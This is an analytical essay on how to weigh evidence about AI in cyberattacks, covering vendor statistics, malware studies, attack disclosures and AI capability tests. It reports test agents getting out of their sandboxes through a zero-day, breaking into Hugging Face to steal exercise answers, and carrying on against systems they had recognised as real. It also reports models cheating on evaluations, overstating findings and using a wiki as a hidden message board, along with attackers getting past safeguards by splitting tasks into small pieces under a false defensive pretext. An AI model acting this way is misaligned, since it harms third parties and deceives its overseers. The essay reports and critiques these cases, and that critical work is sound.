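Siegel and colleagues also wrote that AI-generated phishing emails had increased by over 1,000 percent since 2022. The headline of the press release they cite, from the email security company SlashNext, gives a rise of 1,265 percent in all phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT. The headline gives only the timing of the rise, but their wording implies that ChatGPT caused it.

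Treating the fall in CrowdStrike's breakout times as a measure of AI's progress is the same mistake. In its annual threat reports, the average for criminal intruders was 98 minutes for 2021, 84 for 2022, 62 for 2023, 48 for 2024 and 29 for 2025. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so chatbots can hardly explain the first drop, and few people think that criminals had AI agents moving through networks in 2023. Intruders could speed up in other ways, such as buying working passwords and using the victim's own remote-access tools instead of installing malware.

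The average breakout time can also fall when no attacker gets faster, because it excludes intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine. In a group of ten intruders, for example, five might need 20 minutes to reach a second machine and five might need 100. If all ten succeed, the average is 60 minutes. If security teams learn to respond within 90 minutes the next year, they stop the five slower intruders, and the average falls to 20 minutes even though only the defence has improved.

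None of this rules out an effect from AI. The drop from 48 to 29 minutes is about 40 percent, and no earlier year in the series had a drop above 26 percent. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had begun to help with this step in 2025, or if more intruders had logged in with stolen passwords. To separate the two explanations, CrowdStrike could take intrusions that began in the same way in the same year and compare those that show signs of an AI agent, such as commands typed faster than a person could manage, with those that don't.

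The CSIS brief quotes CrowdStrike's figure of an 89 percent rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". That figure could rise just because more groups were counted as AI-enabled. Suppose CrowdStrike knew of ten groups using AI in 2024, and these carried out 100 attacks that year. In 2025 it learns that nine more groups have started using chatbots. If every group attacks as often as before and the nine newcomers account for 89 attacks, the total for "AI-enabled" groups rises by 89 percent, while the number of attacks worldwide stays the same.

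If the list of groups were fixed, the increase would show that the same groups had become busier. AI might still not be the reason, because ambitious groups that are already growing may be the quickest to adopt new tools. A useful comparison would be the growth among groups of similar size and type with no known AI use. If those groups also grew by 80 percent in the same year, AI could account for little of the increase.

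### Twelve files out of 405

Malware can be examined directly, so a sample with AI in it avoids the problem with tagging gangs. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42 gathered 405 files from Palo Alto Networks' own analysis system, the public malware repository VirusTotal and published research. A file qualified if AI was part of how it worked, how it reached the victim, or merely its branding, so a cryptocurrency miner with "ChatGPT" in its filename counted. Unit 42 then searched for the files on customers' machines and found 12 of the 405, or 3 percent.

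It sorted the remaining 97 percent into three kinds. The largest was proofs of concept and research code. Many were set up to attack only the machine they ran on or a private network, and some demanded ransom payments to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover money. The second kind came from companies testing whether their defences would catch AI malware they had read about. The third was ordinary malware disguised as an AI product.

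Counting uploads to VirusTotal can overstate the number of AI attacks, because even specialists can mistake a prototype for malware used in a real attack. The security company ESET thought it had found the first AI-powered ransomware in the wild and named it PromptLock, but it was a university research project, according to Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. The prototype ran an open-weight model on the local machine and used it to write attack scripts as it ran.

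The 3 percent figure is the share of known AI-related files that turned up on the machines of one vendor's customers. It could easily be mistaken for the share of attacks or malware that involved AI, but the study doesn't include a total needed to calculate that. The similarity between 3 percent and the 2.6 percent left over from the MIT paper is a coincidence.

Unit 42 overstates its finding when it writes that about 97 percent of the files "exist only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal". It knows only that they didn't appear on its customers' machines. It also contradicts itself by warning that the fake AI products are real threats to the people who download them, since those people presumably have the files on their computers.

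The age of the data is a bigger weakness. Unit 42's endpoint records run from December 2024 to June 2025, so a report with August 2026 in its title relies on data more than a year old. It concludes that malware authors "have not to date succeeded" in using AI to get malware into defended environments. By the time it appeared, or soon afterwards, other vendors had reported AI in live ransomware operations. ZeroFox's *JADEPUFFER and the Arrival of Agentic Ransomware Threats* (2026) describes the first documented ransomware operation that an AI agent ran from end to end. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described an attack that a human operator and an AI agent carried out together.

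The twelve files are also less varied than they might seem, because eight of them belong to FunkSec. Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but it lists eight hashes, and the total is twelve only if all eight are counted. Several researchers have judged that FunkSec's developer wrote part of the ransomware with a language model. Unit 42 adds that seven versions in six days, from 1 to 6 January 2025, suggest AI assistance. That inference is weak because Unit 42 doesn't report how quickly gangs without AI produce new versions, and a programmer can make seven in an afternoon by changing a line and rebuilding each time.

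The other four have looser ties to AI:

- Recipe Lister is a fake recipe finder with a backdoor inside. Unit 42 classes it as a trojanised AI application but describes no AI in its code.
- A backdoor called Oyster arrived in a fake Dropbox installer. Unit 42 remarks that attackers use AI to write such loaders quickly, and gives no evidence about this one.
- The password stealer Rhadamanthys came at the end of a chain of infection in which, according to earlier reporting, attackers had used AI.
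- A file posing as part of a Chinese antivirus program got in because campaigns with AI-themed lures had delivered it.

So perhaps nine of the twelve involved AI in how they were made or delivered, and eight of those came from one gang in one week. Counting files also leaves out how far each one spread. Recipe Lister is one of the 405 files, but it reached more than 50 organisations, set off over 9,600 alerts and would probably rank first by number of victims.

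Palo Alto Networks reports that its products detected all twelve files and blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer. This is some evidence that the products worked, because Unit 42 searched separately for the presence of a file and for an alert, and so could have found a file that triggered no alert. But it could search only for files that somebody had already identified, so the 405 did not include any malware that nobody had recognised.

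Twelve files is a small sample to generalise from in any case. If the files were independent, a product that misses 22 percent of such files would still have a one in twenty chance of catching all twelve. But eight of them are near-identical builds, which are not really separate tests. If we count the five families instead, a product that misses 45 percent would have the same chance of catching all five.

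Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how malware is written but not how it behaves, so existing defences catch it. That seems right for the files in the study. But the conclusion doesn't cover malware like that from the May 2026 case at Sophos, which showed no sign of AI. A collection of files recognisable as AI malware would leave such malware out, and it may be harder to catch.

### What Proofpoint's analysts notice

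Selena Larson, a threat researcher at the email security company Proofpoint, goes further than Unit 42. In a talk in Dublin on 11 November 2026, she called the idea that AI makes attackers "better, faster and stronger" marketing nonsense that the data do not support. She argued that in many cases AI has made their attacks worse. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports her examples.

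Proofpoint often comes across AI-written malware that doesn't run, or whose comments don't match what the code does. It also tracks TA4903, a gang that used to send convincing messages impersonating American government departments. Since the gang started using AI, its emails often don't match their own subject lines and attachments, and some have no text at all. Its fake websites now look alike. In August 2026, attackers used language models to write BlueMoon, an exploit for a set of browser flaws, from the notes published with the software updates. The exploit frequently misbehaved and was noisy enough for defenders to spot easily.

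The broken malware is the weakest of these as evidence, because analysts recognise AI code partly by its mistakes. They may identify AI code from a confused comment but mistake clean code from the same model for human work. The samples they recognise would therefore make AI-written malware look bad even if most of it were good. Hidden AI use, discussed in the previous section, thus leads people to underestimate the quality of AI-written malware as well as its quantity.

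TA4903 is a better test because Proofpoint was following the gang before it used AI, so it could compare the same people's emails from before and after. Proofpoint also didn't need sloppy writing to know who had sent them. The emails got worse, which counts against the claim that AI improves every attacker, but this doesn't show whether the gang now steals less. Larson accepts that AI has let criminals work faster and on a larger scale, so volume may make up for the worse emails. Coker's account has no figures for emails sent or money stolen.

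BlueMoon is evidence both for and against Larson's claim. The exploit was poor, but the attackers had used an AI model to turn the notes on a software update into a more or less working attack. Larson herself says the biggest shift is that attackers can now exploit known flaws faster and more easily, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing "faster" as marketing. Her claim holds up better if limited to sophistication and to the attackers Proofpoint watches.

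### What 832 banned accounts reveal

An AI company sees its users' requests, including those that leave no trace in the finished malware. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's requests against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques grouped into 14 tactics, and recorded 13,873 observations.

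Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. About 69 percent developed attack tools, nearly always malware, and about 65 percent disguised files or code. Far fewer asked for help inside a victim's network, with only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, using Claude for lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next). Breakout time measures the speed of this step. If few attackers used AI for it before March 2026, AI is less likely to be a main cause of the fall in CrowdStrike's average breakout times. However, these figures cover only Claude. Attackers may have used other models for lateral movement, or had AI write a program beforehand to do it.

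In a single year, 560 of the banned accounts used one company's models to develop malware. Unit 42 found 405 AI-related files from all sources, and some of those contained no AI. Much of what the 560 accounts produced may never have worked or never have left the attacker's computer, but the comparison still suggests that files recognisable as AI malware are a small part of the malware that AI has helped to write.

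Logs can't establish the outcome of an attack. A company can see someone build a password stealer and never learn whether it stole a password. Logs also don't show uplift, since nobody knows how the same person would have managed without Claude. Guru and colleagues give each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. They say the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. They add the three parts instead of multiplying them, so that an account with working malware and no known victim still gets a substantial score. That makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but the scores don't measure the amount of harm.

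The percentages describe the 832 accounts and can't safely be applied to all attackers who use AI. Anthropic banned more accounts in the period but included only those with enough detail to map. The sample also leaves out people who use other companies' models, run their own, or misused Claude without getting caught. An attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking questions is probably harder to catch than one who asks for ransomware, which would inflate the share of accounts that develop malware.

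The share of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers conduct more sophisticated operations. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their evidence is a rising share of a selected group, which could rise even if the number of attackers fell.

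They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. A plausible improvement could account for the whole increase. Suppose 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 20 percent of the low-risk group and 10 percent of the higher-risk group, so 100 of the 300 accounts it catches, or 33 percent, are higher-risk. By the second half, it has become better at spotting work inside victims' networks and catches 25 percent of the higher-risk group, but still 20 percent of the low-risk group. The higher-risk share is then 250 of 450 accounts, or 56 percent, although the attackers have not changed their behaviour.

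Some details suggest the change was real. Requests to find accounts on a network and to automate the removal of data became more common, while tool-building and phishing became less common, which fits attackers increasingly working on live targets. But these shifts were only about 6 to 12 percent, and the typical account used 16 techniques in both halves. It isn't obvious how such small changes in technique would move so many accounts into a higher category, unless another part of the score, such as impact, rose more. The number of techniques is also a poor guide to danger. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts had used more.

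If Anthropic still has its records from the first half of the year, it could find out how much of the rise is real by running its newer detectors over them and counting the higher-risk accounts it had missed.

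## Reports of single attacks

A report on one attack can prove that a kind of attack has happened at least once, which refutes any claim that it never would. It can't show how common such attacks are, because companies publish the cases that surprised them and don't publish the rest. It also can't show that the attackers needed AI, unless somebody works out what they could have done without it. The attack on French supermarkets' refrigerators, for instance, didn't require AI.

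### What Claude did for GTG-1002

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. According to its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers wrote a program that split each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the attackers told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Claude scanned networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. It mostly used ordinary open-source tools.

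The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into "a handful". Anthropic gives no exact number, and it counts only the intrusions it could validate. If there were five, the group succeeded against about one target in six. Judging whether that rate is high or low for a state-sponsored group requires knowing how often such groups succeed without AI.

The most widely repeated figure is the share of the work done by AI. Anthropic's full report puts it at 80 to 90 percent of "tactical" work. The shorter accompanying web post applies the same percentage to "the campaign", which is a larger claim because a campaign also includes choosing the targets and building the program. Neither document defines a unit of work. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity.

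The AI's share of the work in an attack depends heavily on the unit used to measure it. The full report gives times for two examples. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spends five to twenty minutes. The AI's share of the time in these examples is between 86 and 99 percent. Its share of the steps would be even higher, since Claude handled thousands of requests and people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per target. But its share was zero for the decisions to approve the move to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go further into a network and the final choice of data to take, which people made.

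Counting the time the attackers spent writing their program could also lower the figure a great deal. Suppose Claude worked ten hours on each of 30 targets and people worked one hour on each. Claude then did 300 of the 330 hours of work, or 91 percent. If the attackers had first spent 300 hours writing the program, Claude's share would fall to 48 percent.

Anthropic also argues that the pace "proves" the model was working autonomously. The pace shows that nobody typed each request, but a simple script can also send several requests a second. Better evidence is that Claude read the results of a scan, picked out a flaw, researched how to exploit it and wrote the code, work that used to take a skilled person.

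Some of Claude's work was worthless. It claimed to have working passwords when it didn't, and it presented public information as secret discoveries. The full report says Claude "frequently overstated findings", while the web post says only that it "didn't always work perfectly". Neither document gives an error rate. People had to check Claude's results, and that time should count toward the human share of the work.

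### What outsiders could check

Outsiders could check almost none of this because Anthropic named no victims and published no indicators of compromise. Without those indicators, a company that feared it was among the 30 did not know what to search its records for.

Some security specialists dismissed the report as marketing. Anthropic has a general interest in advertising its model, but the report itself gave further grounds for suspicion. It calls the campaign a first of its kind and ends by advising security teams to try AI for defence. It also says the case "likely reflects" how attackers use rival models, which Anthropic couldn't observe.

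Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem*, a post by a technology advisory firm, gives the usual reply that only the provider sees such evidence. This is true of the 80 to 90 percent figure, because only Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do. But the victims have their own records, and Anthropic says it notified affected organisations and the authorities, so any of them could confirm that an intrusion took place. An outside investigator could also read the transcripts without publishing them.

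No victim or outside investigator seems to have publicly confirmed the campaign since. The one correction came the day after publication, when Anthropic changed "thousands of requests per second" in the web post to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". The original figure was too high by a factor of hundreds or more, and no outsider had the logs to show the error.

Later events have made the account easier to believe. AI agents have taken over whole test networks without help, and Google has described a fully automated attack. But the newer agents run on stronger models, so their success doesn't confirm how much Claude did in September 2025.

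### PromptLock had no victim

Indicators of compromise aren't conclusive either. In late August, ESET (2025) published the hashes of seven files and announced that PromptLock, which it had found on VirusTotal, was the first known AI-powered ransomware. PromptLock was a university prototype whose AI model wrote scripts that could search a computer and select, copy and encrypt files.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) describe the prototype they built at New York University. CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* reports that they uploaded it to VirusTotal during final testing, and iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* adds that they hadn't clearly marked where it came from.

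ESET made less of a mistake than many accounts suggest. iTnews writes that the company mistook the files for working ransomware made by criminals. But ESET wrote in its post that nobody had seen PromptLock in an attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished, and CyberScoop confirms that ESET's researchers told it much the same at the time. However, the caveat appeared below a headline about the first AI-powered ransomware, and the headline spread without it. Md Raz, the lead author of the university's paper, told CyberScoop that being "presented as in the wild really made coverage widespread".

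Asking whether the attack had a victim would have caught the error, since by ESET's own account there was none. The function for destroying data was also missing, and the ransom note gave a Bitcoin address that, as ESET noted in its announcement, was linked to the currency's creator. A criminal would be unlikely to collect payment there. A search of the research literature would not have found the paper on the day of the announcement, because it appeared shortly afterward, but would have found it within a week. The hashes let anyone confirm that the files existed, but not that anyone had used them.

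The paper itself claims more than the prototype did. Raz and colleagues describe a complete ransomware campaign "without human involvement", but their threat model assumes that the attacker is already on the victim's machine and that the machine can reach a language model over the internet. They leave out how the attacker gets in, gains higher privileges, evades security software, spreads to other machines, and negotiates and collects the ransom. The prototype therefore covers the middle of the attack chain but not the first and last stages, which determine whether criminals make money.

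Raz also told The Hacker News (2025) that the false alarm showed that such systems are sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. That doesn't follow, because analysts can't tell from a file whether its author is a student or a criminal, and hand-written research ransomware could have misled the press just as easily.

SecurityWeek's *PromptLock Only PoC, but AI-Powered Ransomware Is Real* pointed out that attackers were already using AI for extortion in 2025. The same week, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them.

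### Test agents mistaken for attackers

Unlike PromptLock, a prototype that many people took for a crime, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was real, but it turned out to have no criminal behind it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. For its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct how the intruders got in and which passwords they touched. It couldn't tell from the logs which model had carried out the attack, who had started it or why. The company informed law enforcement and wrote that the attack matched the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. On 20 July Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it a shift "from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations".

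The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, both with reduced safeguards, on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. The agents had no direct internet access, but they found a zero-day in the server that supplied them with software packages and used it to get online. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, and broke in to get them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

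The incident is better evidence of capability than most tests, because Hugging Face was a real company with its own defenders and nobody had planted a way in. It is not evidence that criminals were running such agents, though a reader could easily have concluded that on 20 July. Some accounts remained ambiguous even after OpenAI's explanation. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), from 27 July, calls the case "the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack". "Autonomous" is fair, since nobody sent the agents to Hugging Face. But a security team that counts the case among attacks by spies and extortionists will overestimate how many of those attacks already use such agents.

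OpenAI's announcement prompted others to look through their own records, and more cases followed. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, has kept a dated log of them. They differ in how the agents got online and in who can vouch for the account:

| Whose agents or test | How the agents got online | Who made it public | Who else has confirmed or checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
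| OpenAI, breach of Hugging Face, July | Exploited a zero-day | Hugging Face, without knowing whose agents they were | Hugging Face; the security company CrowdStrike; METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, three organisations, from April | Connection left open by mistake | Anthropic | The testing company Irregular joined the review; METR's was still to come at the end of August |
| AISI, agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models, July | AISI gave them access on purpose | AISI | OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the incident |
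| Meta, one company, reported in August | Connection left open by mistake | The press, then Meta | Irregular responded to reporters |
| Google, three companies, May | Unclear, in a test run by Irregular | The *Wall Street Journal* asked, then Google confirmed | No independent review reported |
| OpenAI, public wikis, from May | Had controlled web access for research tasks | Outside researchers | Wikimedia found OpenAI agents' activity on its own sites |

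METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, carried out the most independent of these checks. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI without payment. But Redwood states that they looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the earlier warning signs, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems or the quality of OpenAI's investigation.

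Many headlines, such as ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), described all these agents as having escaped. Anthropic explains in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it had instructed the models to break into a fictional target and told them that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. Four of the six runs involved a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional one. Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) also applies "escaped" to agents that AISI had deliberately put online.

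In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) refers to an "autonomous attack". Huo (2026) explained on American public radio that Meta's model had not hacked its way out and that the cause was human error. The difference matters when judging capability. OpenAI's agents got out by finding a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's got into real systems mainly through weak passwords and pages that required no password.

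Blaming human error can also excuse too much of the models' behavior. In all four runs against the company mistakenly targeted because of its name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but no run stopped for that reason. Another model, Mythos 5, uploaded malware to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Anthropic calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic has the most to gain from that classification, and its own account includes evidence for and against it.

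These cases are also not independent. Irregular ran tests involved in the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and at least the first three companies trace the problem to a misconfiguration at Irregular. The four similar disclosures therefore look like a broader pattern than they are. Incident lists can inflate the number further. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has two entries from 6 August for what appears to be the same Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the victim's systems, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred.

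Two of the disclosures include a denominator, which is rare. Anthropic found six runs with unauthorised access to real systems among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts, or roughly one for every six attempts. The two rates are compatible because AISI had put its agents online and counted failed attempts on real targets, while Anthropic's agents were meant to be offline and it counted successful break-ins. Neither rate measures how often criminals use AI agents.

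### When the author gains from the story

Forrester's post mainly warns that security teams that cynically dismiss AI companies' disclosures as hype develop blind spots and become complacent. Forrester concedes that the disclosures are marketing, meant to show customers that the company detected the abuse and stopped it. But it says they also contain information nobody would otherwise have, such as that attackers use AI mostly to speed up old methods.

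This is a good argument against dismissing the reports, but a weaker reason to believe any particular number in them. Forrester goes further than the evidence when it suggests using the disclosures as "ammo" for bigger security budgets. It also claims in the post that we are closer to a fully autonomous attack today than yesterday, but that claim would have been hard to refute at any time.

Asking who could contradict a claim if it were false is a more useful test than asking about the author's motive. If Anthropic had invented the GTG-1002 campaign, the organisations and authorities it says it notified could have exposed it. If it had only overstated the AI's share of the work as 80 percent when it was 60, nobody outside the company could have known. Readers therefore have more reason to believe that the campaign took place than to trust the percentage.

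The same test rules out the suspicion, raised in one commentary in Willison's log, that the Hugging Face breach was a publicity stunt. Hugging Face had its own logs. The maker of the package server fixed the flaws and credited OpenAI staff with finding them. Modal confirmed that the agents had used a computing service that one of its customers had left open to anyone. A stunt would have required all of them to take part. The story also hurt OpenAI, which delayed a model and received a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports.

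In 2026 the companies served their own interests more by withholding information than by making it up. Google knew in July that Gemini had broken into three companies but confirmed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. It said the cases didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about agents that had used the wiki as a message board. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, reported that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May.

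Omission can also make a true sentence misleading. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Its technical report dates that discovery to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents using an improvised message board in May, and an alert in June had led them to the same activity. A reader who automatically distrusted AI companies would have expected them to exaggerate what their models can do, which would not have helped the reader notice these omissions.

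### Facts that a case report needs

Five kinds of fact would let readers judge a case without having to trust its author. The published accounts of GTG-1002 and the Hugging Face breach differ widely in how many they supply:

| Fact | Why readers need it | GTG-1002 | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | To see who noticed what, and when | Detected in mid-September 2025, with no date for any intrusion | Almost day by day, including missed warnings |
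| Human actions | To see how much the AI did by itself | Types of approval and rough times, but not the work of building the program | People set the exercises and reduced the safeguards, but nobody chose the target |
| Failures | To judge reliability | Invented passwords and most targets not known to be breached, with no error rate | Some failed attempts described, with no overall success rate |
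| Comparison with ordinary tools | To judge whether AI was needed | Only that people couldn't match the request rate | The victim's view that a person could have used the same flaws, but more slowly |
| Outside confirmation | To catch errors and inventions | None public | The victim, and reviewers with access to OpenAI's records |

The comparison is the hardest part to supply, and neither case has a proper one. Hugging Face's view is informed, but it comes from people who had just read how the break-in worked. Anthropic or one of the victims could make a better comparison by rebuilding one of the breached networks and giving experienced testers the same open-source tools without Claude. If the testers got in after two days, AI had saved the attackers time on that target. If several teams failed, AI had probably given the attackers something they couldn't easily have got elsewhere.

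## Capability tests, demonstrations and controlled trials

Rebuilding a breached network and having testers attack it would turn a case report into an experiment. People who test AI models routinely run experiments like this. They choose the target, the tools and the number of attempts, and they can count the failures, which attackers seldom publish. But they also create the test situation, and a real attacker may face an easier or harder one.

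### From exam questions to real software

The simplest tests are sets of questions. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) put 100 technical questions to AI models, worded as an attacker might type them into a chatbot. The models rarely refused, and their answers were moderately accurate. A test like this is cheap to run and resembles the way many criminals use chatbots, but it can't show whether a model would detect that its advice had failed and try something else. Question sets can also leave gaps, and none of these 100 questions dealt with getting into a network or moving between machines inside it.

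In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each exercise tests a few skills in isolation, and the model is told that there is something to find. Once a model has completed every task in a set of exercises, the set also can't show whether its successor is better. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set.

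AISI ran into the same limit with its "time horizons". It estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, then works out the length of exercise that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview then completed all six of the longest exercises, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write). Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The cap keeps models comparable over time, but the published horizons therefore understate what an attacker with a larger token budget could achieve.

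A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to get through step by step, so it tests whether the model can keep a plan going for hours. In most ranges, the testers give the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain. They also often leave out the security staff.

Other tests use programs that people actually run. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can write working exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, the strongest models ran code of their own choosing for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Chinese model Kimi K3 never got that far, but it scored 32 percent because the benchmark also gives credit for earlier stages,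 such as making the program crash. The score therefore does not mean that Kimi K3 could hijack Chrome a third of the time. The benchmark also does not test finding the flaw, luring a victim to the page or anything that follows the exploit.

Models can also raise their scores by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. That month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their exercises. A score obtained this way is weak evidence that a model can solve the exercises, though stealing the answers from a real company shows considerable offensive capability.

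### AISI's simulated networks

The speed of progress on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network, caught the institute itself off guard, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC after Mythos Preview completed an earlier one, The Last Ones, in April. These are the main published results, newest first:

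| Date | Model | Network | Full compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Never |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
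| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | Never |

Test results depend as much on the network as on the model. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completes The Last Ones, an older network, on average, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but it never solved Zero Energy. A test on The Last Ones alone might have suggested that the model could take over almost any network.

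The April test of Mythos Preview is the best known of these, and it can easily be used to overstate or understate the model's capability. The test network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to get from reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

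In AISI's test, a model took over a network in three of ten attempts. All ten attempts were on the same network, so the result contains no information about how companies differ and can't support the claim that AI can now take over three company networks in ten. Even for that network, ten attempts leave a 95 percent interval for the success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. The model also started with access that many attackers never get.

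The model failed seven times out of ten on a network nobody was defending, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 83 percent, provided that nobody notices the failures. A larger budget would probably have raised the success rate, and a criminal with some skill could have taken over wherever the model got stuck. Within weeks, a newer version of the same model succeeded six times out of ten. Chance could explain the difference, but the newer version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial site that no model had completed before.

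Failing a test doesn't always show that a model lacks the ability being tested. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result revealed little about its ability to attack industrial controls.

In April, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had network access, but that nobody could yet say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

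Testers usually switch off the safeguards of American models, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. Its maker, Moonshot AI, had announced that it would let anyone download the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two other downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held, criminals could have something like GPT-6 Astra without safeguards in 2027. AISI warns against assuming that the gap will hold, because it was measured against models released before the jump in capability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

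### Networks with defenders

No security team was watching Zero Energy, so *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) provides more direct evidence of how defenders affect an attack's success. It tested AI attackers on simulated networks of 2 to about 30 machines. On undefended networks, the attackers succeeded between 41 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the network. When AI agents defended the same kinds of network, the range fell to between 0 and 55 percent.

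So tests without defenders can greatly overstate an attacker's chances. The top of the range is still 55 percent. The best attacker in the study was Opus 4.6, which never completed The Last Ones, and newer models would probably do better against the same defence. Every successful move from one machine to another relied on login details, and much of the outcome depended on the quality of the monitoring. The defenders were also AI agents, and a human team might react more slowly or see through more tricks.

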